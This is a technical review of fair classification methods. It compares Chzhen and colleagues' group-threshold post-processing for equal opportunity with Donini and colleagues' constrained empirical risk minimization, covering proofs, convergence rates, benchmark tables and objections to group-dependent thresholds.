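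The reviewer who objected to atoms also called it an "unfortunate sleight-of-hand" to derive the optimal rule under exact fairness and then prove fairness only in the limit, but conceded that exact fairness on the true distribution is unattainable. The DEO depends on η, which nobody observes, so errors in the estimate η̂ affect any rule tuned with it. Other methods also leave some disparity. When Zeng and colleagues set their method to produce zero disparity in acceptance rates on the Adult data, the average disparity over 1,000 repetitions was 0.008.

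### The accuracy proof

The risk proof uses an intermediate classifier g̃. It has the same estimated scores as ĝ but knows the distribution of (X,S) exactly, as if the unlabeled sample were infinite. Its parameter θ̃ makes the two true positive rates, computed with η̂, exactly equal. The excess risk of ĝ then splits into two parts:

R(ĝ) − R(g\*) = [R(g̃) − R(g\*)] + [R(ĝ) − R(g̃)].

The first bracket comes from not knowing η. The dual function D(θ) from the derivation of the optimal rule never exceeds the risk of a fair classifier, so R(g\*) is at least D(θ̃). The intermediate classifier solves the minimization problem behind D(θ̃), except that it has η̂ in place of η, so its risk cannot be far above D(θ̃) if η̂ is accurate. The first bracket is at most

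4·E|η̂(X,S) − η(X,S)| + 4e₁/P(Y=1 | S=1) + 4e₀/P(Y=1 | S=0),

and all three terms go to zero as n grows.

The second bracket comes from having only N unlabeled records. The same argument applies, with θ̃ as the optimum and the algorithm's estimate θ̂ as the substitute. It leaves another multiple of the error of η̂, twice the empirical unfairness, and several differences between true and sample averages. One of these differences involves the correction θ̂·η̂(x,s)/mₛ, which can be as large as 2/c, so the sampling error is of order 1/(c√N). This error vanishes under the condition that c√N goes to infinity.

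The appendix has a small error here. It replaces the correction, which varies from person to person, with a constant. Taking the worst case over θ/mₛ instead gives a valid bound of the same order, so the theorem still holds.

### Why more unlabeled data cannot repair poor scores

With unlimited unlabeled data, ĝ becomes g̃, and g̃ is only as good as η̂. The unlabeled records show how the scores are distributed in each group, but not whether people with a score of 0.6 are qualified 60% of the time.

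In the worked example, η is uniform on [0, 1] in group 1 and on [0, 0.8] in group 0. Suppose that η̂ equals η in group 1 but is 0.1 too high for everyone in group 0, and that N is infinite. The algorithm then finds θ = 0.022, with thresholds of 0.523 for group 1 and 0.479 for group 0.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the score η̂ | 0.523 | 0.479 |
| Corresponding value of η | 0.523 | 0.379 |
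| True positive rate according to η̂ | 0.726 | 0.726 |
| Actual true positive rate | 0.726 | 0.776 |

The empirical unfairness is exactly zero, but the DEO is 0.050. The risk is 0.278, compared with 0.272 for the optimal fair rule. The correction does harm here, because if both thresholds were left at 1/2, the error in group 0's scores would happen to equalize the actual rates at 0.750, and the risk would be 0.275. Only more labels or a better model would help.

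### Convergence rates

Theorem 4.5 gives no rate of convergence. Two of the reviewers asked for finite-sample results, and one of them wanted to know how n and N interact. Chzhen and colleagues reply in Remark 4.6 that their proof would yield such results, but that the rate depends on how fast one can learn η, which varies a great deal between settings. The meta-review had also advised against adding much unreviewed material and suggested a follow-on paper.

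For fairness, the bound in Appendix C.1 already answers most of the reviewer's question, since the contributions of n and N simply add up. One only has to put in a rate for η̂. If η is Lipschitz (its slope is bounded) and there are d features, standard estimators have an average error of order n^(−1/(d+2)). As long as the average scores stay well away from zero, the expected DEO is then at most of order

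n^(−1/(d+2)) + N^(−1/2).

With ten features, halving the first term takes 4,096 times as many labeled records, and halving the second takes four times as many unlabeled ones. These are worst-case figures when smoothness is the only assumption. The error falls much faster with a correct parametric model.

Denis and colleagues obtained a stronger fairness guarantee, but for demographic parity. If the user tolerates a disparity of ε, the expected disparity of their classifier is at most ε + C/√N, however bad the estimated scores are. The bound does not involve the labeled sample. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) gives a similar bound for predicting numbers instead of classes, and it too depends only on the unlabeled sample. These guarantees do not carry over to the 2019 method, because demographic parity compares acceptance rates, which can be measured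 on unlabeled data, whereas the 2019 method's criterion, equal opportunity, depends on who is qualified.

Accuracy depends on the quality of the scores under either criterion. Denis et al. analyze a risk that includes a penalty for unfairness. For Lipschitz probabilities, they bound the excess risk by the larger of n^(−1/(d+2)) and N^(−1/2), up to constants. If differences between class probabilities also have a bounded density, so that few people are close to a threshold, both rates are squared, up to logarithmic factors. With enough unlabeled data, these rates match the best possible rates for ordinary classification.

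Zeng and colleagues asked how well any method could do. They proved a minimax lower bound, meaning a limit on the worst-case performance of every possible method, again for demographic parity. When fairness requires moving the thresholds and the disparity changes continuously with them, the fairness-aware excess risk is at least of order

n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d)) + n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ)).

Here β measures the smoothness of η, and a larger γ means fewer people can be near the thresholds. The first term is the usual error from learning η. The second is the error from locating the thresholds, and it dominates only if γ is greater than 1 + d/(2β). Having few people near a threshold makes classification easier, but it also makes the threshold harder to locate, because moving it barely changes the disparity. In the common case γ = 1, requiring fairness does not slow the rate. Their method, a refined version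 of group-wise thresholding, attains the bound. They expect the analysis to extend to equal opportunity, but their setting has a single labeled sample, so we cannot tell from it how much a separate unlabeled sample would help.

Sharma and colleagues work with equal opportunity itself and isolate the part of the error that comes from N. They assume that the true probabilities η are known for a sample of people, hold θ fixed and estimate the two group thresholds. The average estimate differs from the true threshold by at most a term of order 1/√N plus an exponentially small one. The constant in the 1/√N term grows quickly when a group has few qualified members. It is roughly proportional to p^(−3/2), where p is the probability that a random person is both qualified and in the group. Halving p therefore multiplies the constant by about 2.8, and keeping the term the same size takes about eight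 times as many records.

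## Comparison with Oneto's constrained training

The main alternative to post-processing is to build fairness into training. Oneto and Pontil, who also worked on the 2019 method, took this approach with Donini and other colleagues in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (2018). Their method, constrained empirical risk minimization (constrained ERM), minimizes a model's error on labeled data subject to a limit on its unfairness.

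### The constraint and its relaxation

In the 2018 setting, labels are +1 and −1, and a model f gives each person a score and accepts those with a positive one. A loss function ℓ measures how bad a score is, given the true label. For each group, take the average loss over its qualified members:

Lₛ⁺(f) = E[ℓ(f(X),Y) | Y=1, S=s].

A model is ε-fair if |L₁⁺(f) − L₀⁺(f)| ≤ ε. If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, Lₛ⁺ is the share of qualified people in group s whom the model rejects. The left side is then the DEO, and ε = 0 gives equal opportunity. Constrained ERM selects the model with the lowest average loss on the labeled sample among those in a chosen class that meet the sample version of this constraint.

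With the 0/1 loss, this problem is not convex and is hard to solve. Donini and colleagues therefore make two replacements. In the objective they use the hinge loss, as in a support vector machine (SVM). In the constraint they use the linear loss (1 − y·f(x))/2, which turns it into

½·|Ê[f(X) | Y=1, S=1] − Ê[f(X) | Y=1, S=0]| ≤ ε̂,

where Ê is an average over the labeled sample and ε̂ is the tolerance on that sample. So the constraint now compares the average scores of qualified people and not their acceptance rates.

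Qualified people in two groups can have the same average score but different acceptance rates. Suppose four qualified people in group 1 have scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, and four in group 0 have −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. Both averages are zero, so the constraint holds exactly, but the model accepts three of the four in group 1 and one of the four in group 0, giving a DEO of 0.5.

Proposition 1 of the 2018 paper bounds the discrepancy. The DEO on the sample exceeds the gap in the relaxed constraint by at most

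Δ̂ = ½·Σₛ |Ê[sign(f(X)) − f(X) | Y=1, S=s]|,

which is 0.5 in the example, so the bound is tight there. One can compute Δ̂ after training. Donini and colleagues found values between 0.03 and 0.06 on five real datasets. These are small, but no smaller than most of the DEOs that their method achieves, so the bound alone would not certify those results.

### Orthogonality and preprocessing

A kernel model computes f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, where φ maps a person's features to a vector (possibly of infinite dimension) and w is a vector of weights. Let u be the average φ(x) of the qualified people in group 1 minus that of the qualified people in group 0. The average scores of these two sets of people differ by ⟨w, u⟩, so with ε̂ = 0 the relaxed constraint requires w to be orthogonal to u. This means the score can't depend on the direction in which the two averages of φ(x) differ. A standard SVM solver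 can handle this as one extra linear constraint.

For a linear model, preprocessing the data is enough. Pick the feature i with the largest |uᵢ|, solve ⟨w, u⟩ = 0 for its weight, and substitute. This removes feature i and replaces every other feature with

x̃ⱼ = xⱼ − xᵢ·uⱼ/uᵢ.

For example, if qualified people average 5 and 3 on two features in group 1, and 3 and 2 in group 0, then u = (2, 1) and the new feature is x₂ − x₁/2. Its average is 0.5 in both groups, so any linear model trained on it satisfies the constraint. The paper prints the ratio upside down, as uᵢ/uⱼ, which would give averages of −7 and −4 in groups 1 and 0. A reviewer for NIPS 2018 (now NeurIPS) asked about this ratio, but the published version still has the misprint.

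Preprocessing also works with other linear methods. On a medical dataset with 279 features, Donini and colleagues combined it with the lasso, which selects a small set of features. This combination had a DEO of 0.03 and an accuracy of 0.77, while a lasso tuned only for accuracy had a DEO of 0.11 and an accuracy of 0.79.

If the group is one of the features, coded 0 or 1, its entry in u is 1, so the constraint sets its weight to −Σⱼ wⱼuⱼ, summed over the other features. The linear model then scores both groups by the same formula on the other features and shifts the cutoff for one group by this weight. Linear constrained ERM therefore also applies a different threshold to each group, though its shift equalizes average scores.

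Oneto, Donini and Pontil (2019), in *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, extended the approach to numerical outcomes and to continuous sensitive attributes such as income. They divide both into bins and, within each outcome bin, compare the model's errors across the attribute bins. In a test on 5,000 students at the University of Genoa, with gender as the sensitive attribute, the constraint reduced the unfairness of a kernel model's grade predictions from 0.12 to 0.06 and raised the average percentage error from 13.7 to 14.1.

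### What the 2018 guarantees cover

Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper assumes that the model class is learnable. This means that, with high probability, the average loss on n records is within B(n) of the true average for every model in the class at once, and that B(n) goes to zero as n grows. For bounded kernel models with a well-behaved loss, B(n) is of order 1/√n.

Let nₛ⁺ be the number of qualified people in group s in the labeled sample, and set ε̂ = ε + B(n₁⁺) + B(n₀⁺). This is loose enough that the best ε-fair model in the class, f\*, meets the constraint on the sample with high probability. The trained model f̂ then has no higher loss on the sample than f\*, and it follows that

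L(f̂) ≤ L(f\*) + 2B(n) and |L₁⁺(f̂) − L₀⁺(f̂)| ≤ ε + 2B(n₁⁺) + 2B(n₀⁺).

Oneto and Pontil, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, criticize its results in their 2019 paper with Chzhen, Denis and Hebiri. The five call the assumptions on the model class restrictive, and they write that the 2018 paper considers only convex approximations, whose relation to the original classification problem is unclear.

The first criticism is justified in that f\* is only the best fair model within the class, while the 2019 theorem compares with the best fair classifier of any kind. But a reviewer of the submission by Chzhen and colleagues asked whether such assumptions weren't common, and they are. The 2019 theorem also requires η̂ to converge to η. This fails if one uses logistic regression and η does not have the logistic form, whereas Theorem 1 still guarantees a result close to the best fair model in the class.

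The second criticism is too strong as a description of Theorem 1, which holds for any loss with respect to which the class is learnable. For linear classifiers with a fixed number of features, that includes the 0/1 loss. But the criticism is right about the algorithm that Donini and colleagues run. For the relaxed problem, they show only that the hinge loss bounds the error from above and that the DEO is within Δ̂ of the relaxed gap. A model with the lowest hinge loss may not have close to the lowest error, and Δ̂ is not guaranteed to shrink as the data grow. A NIPS reviewer had suggested stronger results on the link between the relaxed and original problems as future work.

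Constrained ERM measures unfairness on people whose labels are known, so badly estimated probabilities cannot make it look smaller than it is. The 2019 paper does not mention this theoretical advantage. For bounded kernel models, the fairness bound for constrained ERM shrinks like 1/√nₛ⁺, while the 2019 bound contains the error of η̂, which may shrink much more slowly. However, the constrained ERM bound applies to the loss used in the constraint, which in practice is the linear loss.

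### How the approaches differ in use

| | Constrained ERM (2018) | Group thresholds (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Best fair model in a chosen class | Best fair classifier of any kind |
| Approximations | Hinge loss for error, average scores for true positive rates | Estimates of η and of the score distributions |
| Making an existing model fair | Train it again | Keep it and search for θ |
| Base models | Linear and kernel models | Any model that outputs probabilities |
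| Data used for fairness | Labeled, qualified people in each group | Unlabeled people in each group |
| Group needed for decisions | Optional | Yes, in the main method |

### The benchmark results

Chzhen and colleagues compared the two approaches on the five datasets from the 2018 paper by Donini and colleagues, who had kept only datasets on which a standard SVM had a DEO above 0.1. The sensitive attribute is sex in Arrhythmia (452 patients) and Adult, ethnicity in COMPAS and Drug (1,885 people, predicting heroin use), and foreign status in German (credit risk).

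For every dataset except Adult, which comes with a fixed test set, the 2019 results are averages over 30 random splits into 70% training and 30% test data. Chzhen and colleagues used cross-validation to find the best accuracy, then chose the settings with the lowest DEO among those that reached at least 90% of it. So even the models without a fairness correction were partly tuned for fairness. The training records served as both the labeled and the unlabeled sample, which the theory does not cover.

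Each cell below gives accuracy, then DEO, for models that use the group as an input.

| Method | Arrhythmia | COMPAS | Adult | German | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.78, 0.13 | 0.75, 0.15 | 0.80, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.11 | 0.81, 0.41 |
| Linear SVM + thresholds | 0.75, 0.04 | 0.73, 0.05 | 0.79, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.04 | 0.78, 0.01 |
| Linear constrained ERM | 0.79, 0.04 | 0.76, 0.04 | 0.77, 0.01 | 0.69, 0.05 | 0.79, 0.05 |
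| Kernel SVM | 0.78, 0.13 | 0.73, 0.14 | 0.82, 0.14 | 0.74, 0.10 | 0.81, 0.38 |
| Kernel SVM + thresholds | 0.77, 0.04 | 0.72, 0.06 | 0.80, 0.02 | 0.73, 0.04 | 0.79, 0.05 |
| Kernel constrained ERM | 0.79, 0.03 | 0.73, 0.05 | 0.81, 0.01 | 0.73, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.07 |
| Random forest | 0.83, 0.09 | 0.77, 0.11 | 0.86, 0.12 | 0.78, 0.09 | 0.86, 0.29 |
| Random forest + thresholds | 0.81, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.04 | 0.85, 0.03 | 0.77, 0.02 | 0.83, 0.04 |

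The thresholded random forest is the most accurate of the fair methods on four datasets and ties on COMPAS. This lead comes from the forest rather than the thresholds. On Adult, it beats kernel constrained ERM by four percentage points (0.85 to 0.81), the same margin by which the uncorrected forest beats the uncorrected kernel SVM. The thresholds reduce DEO from 0.12 to 0.03 and lower accuracy by one point.

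With the same type of model, constrained training does slightly better. Kernel constrained ERM is at least as accurate as the thresholded kernel SVM on all five datasets and has a lower DEO on three. Most of these differences are 0.01 or 0.02, within one standard deviation. The clearest exception is COMPAS with linear models, where constrained ERM has an accuracy of 0.76 and a DEO of 0.04, compared with 0.73 and 0.05 for the thresholded model. Both accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.01.

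The rows may also not be directly comparable. All the average scores for the SVMs, constrained ERM and two older methods are the same to two decimals in the 2018 and 2019 papers, and so are nearly all the standard deviations. Yet the 2018 paper describes 10 repetitions and the 2019 paper 30. The 2019 paper appears to reuse the 2018 scores, in which case the old and new methods were not run on the same random splits.

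Chzhen and colleagues claim only that their method performs comparably to the 2018 one, and argue that theirs is more general because it works with random forests. One reviewer was "more puzzled than satisfied" by this, since forests seemed harder to make fair. The published table partly supports the reviewer, as other methods reach a lower DEO on Adult and Drug.

Another reviewer asked for comparisons with the constrained methods of Agarwal and colleagues and of Cotter and colleagues, which also handle nonlinear models. The reviewer overlooked that kernel constrained ERM is nonlinear too, but the request was a good one. The published paper includes neither method. Agarwal and colleagues' method can train fair forests, so the paper can claim to be more general than the 2018 method, but not more general than constrained training as a whole.

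### When thresholds are enough

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues constructed cases where post-processing fails badly. They use equalized odds, but their main example works equally well for equal opportunity. In that example, half of all people are qualified. Group membership matches the label 90% of the time, and a feature X matches the label 80% of the time, independently of the group once the label is known. The most accurate yes/no classifier accepts everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. Post-processing that uses only these yes/no outputs can be fair only by accepting everyone with the same probability, which gives an error of 50%. Accepting only people with X = 1 would also be fair, with an error of 20%.

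This failure comes from discarding the probabilities, so it does not count against the 2019 method when that method has the true ones. In group 1, η is 0.97 for people with X = 1 and 0.69 for the others, and in group 0 it is 0.31 and 0.03. With θ = 0.3, the optimal rule has thresholds of 0.75 and 0.125, so it accepts exactly the people with X = 1.

A second example, in which the model may use only one of the two variables, does apply. A model trained for accuracy uses the group, so it gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.9 and everyone in group 0 a score of 0.1. No thresholds can recover X from these scores, whereas constrained training would have selected X. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that training has to account for fairness. They also show that plain constrained ERM makes suboptimal use of data, and they propose constrained training followed by a correction on fresh data.

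The largest test so far of whether such cases matter in practice favors thresholds. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from US census surveys with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each. They combined four standard types of model with five fairness methods, including two by Agarwal and colleagues but not Donini's method. They used equalized odds as the fairness criterion.

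A fairness method may look good only because its base model is better. To account for this, they first "unprocess" every model, choosing group thresholds for accuracy alone, to see how accurate it could be without a fairness constraint. They then take the most accurate model and set its group thresholds for each level of permitted unfairness. On every dataset, the result matched or beat all the other models within the 95% confidence intervals.

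On three of the five census datasets, though, a fairness method had produced the most accurate model. The method had found better scores, and adjusting the thresholds then enforced fairness. The datasets are also far larger than those in the 2019 comparison, so the scores were probably close to the true probabilities, and theory predicts that adjusting thresholds is enough in that case. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because of measurement biases and leaked labels, and German because it has only 1,000 records, from 1973 to 1975. Both are among the five datasets in the table above.

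Sakata and Fukuchi's results for demographic parity are more mixed. They compared FairBayes, a thresholding method, with EPO and FairBiNN, which build fairness into training, on Adult, COMPAS and two image datasets. On a measure that rewards good combinations of accuracy and fairness, FairBayes beat both competitors on Adult (0.785, against 0.724 and 0.755) but lost to both on COMPAS (0.760, against 0.819 and 0.841) and on one of the image datasets. On a second measure, which penalizes poor combinations, FairBayes was better than both on all four datasets. These are averages of five runs, and the standard deviations on COMPAS are as large as the differences.

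Their own hybrid method learns a representation of the data during training that moves borderline scores toward the fairest thresholds, then sets the thresholds afterward as FairBayes does. It did better than FairBayes on both measures on every dataset, although only marginally on Adult. So ordinary training does not always give the best scores for thresholding, at least on smaller datasets and images. Cruz and Hardt did not test images.

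### Using group membership in decisions

The main objection to group thresholds is that they treat people differently because of their group. In the worked example with thresholds of 0.556 and 0.444, two applicants from different groups with the same 50% chance of being qualified get different decisions. Chzhen and colleagues acknowledge many authors' point that using the sensitive attribute may not be permitted in practice.

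They reply that removing the attribute from a model's inputs may not remove its influence on the predictions, because other features can reveal the group. The benchmarks support this. On Drug, removing ethnicity from the inputs of a linear SVM lowers the DEO from 0.41 to 0.25, which is still large. On Adult, removing sex from the inputs of a random forest lowers it only from 0.12 to 0.11.

Access to the sensitive attribute can help a method that aims at fairness. In Donini and colleagues' experiments, including the attribute raised the DEO for ordinary SVMs but usually lowered it for constrained ERM, for example from 0.10 to 0.05 on the Drug dataset with a linear model. Constrained ERM can also work without the attribute at decision time, and Oneto and colleagues say the choice depends on each application's legal requirements.

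The group-blind version of the 2019 method did well on the same benchmarks, despite the error in its derivation. Scores are again listed with accuracy first, then DEO.

| Method, without the group as an input | COMPAS | Adult | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.76, 0.10 | 0.84, 0.11 | 0.85, 0.19 |
| Random forest + group-blind correction | 0.76, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.02 | 0.83, 0.06 |
| Kernel constrained ERM | 0.72, 0.08 | 0.77, 0.01 | 0.79, 0.10 |

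The authors' reply shows that a classifier can be unfair even if it ignores group membership. It does not answer the objection that using different standards for different groups is wrong in principle, and it would not satisfy a court that forbids them. A group-blind rule is still partly open to the objection, because the optimal one depends on each person's likely group.
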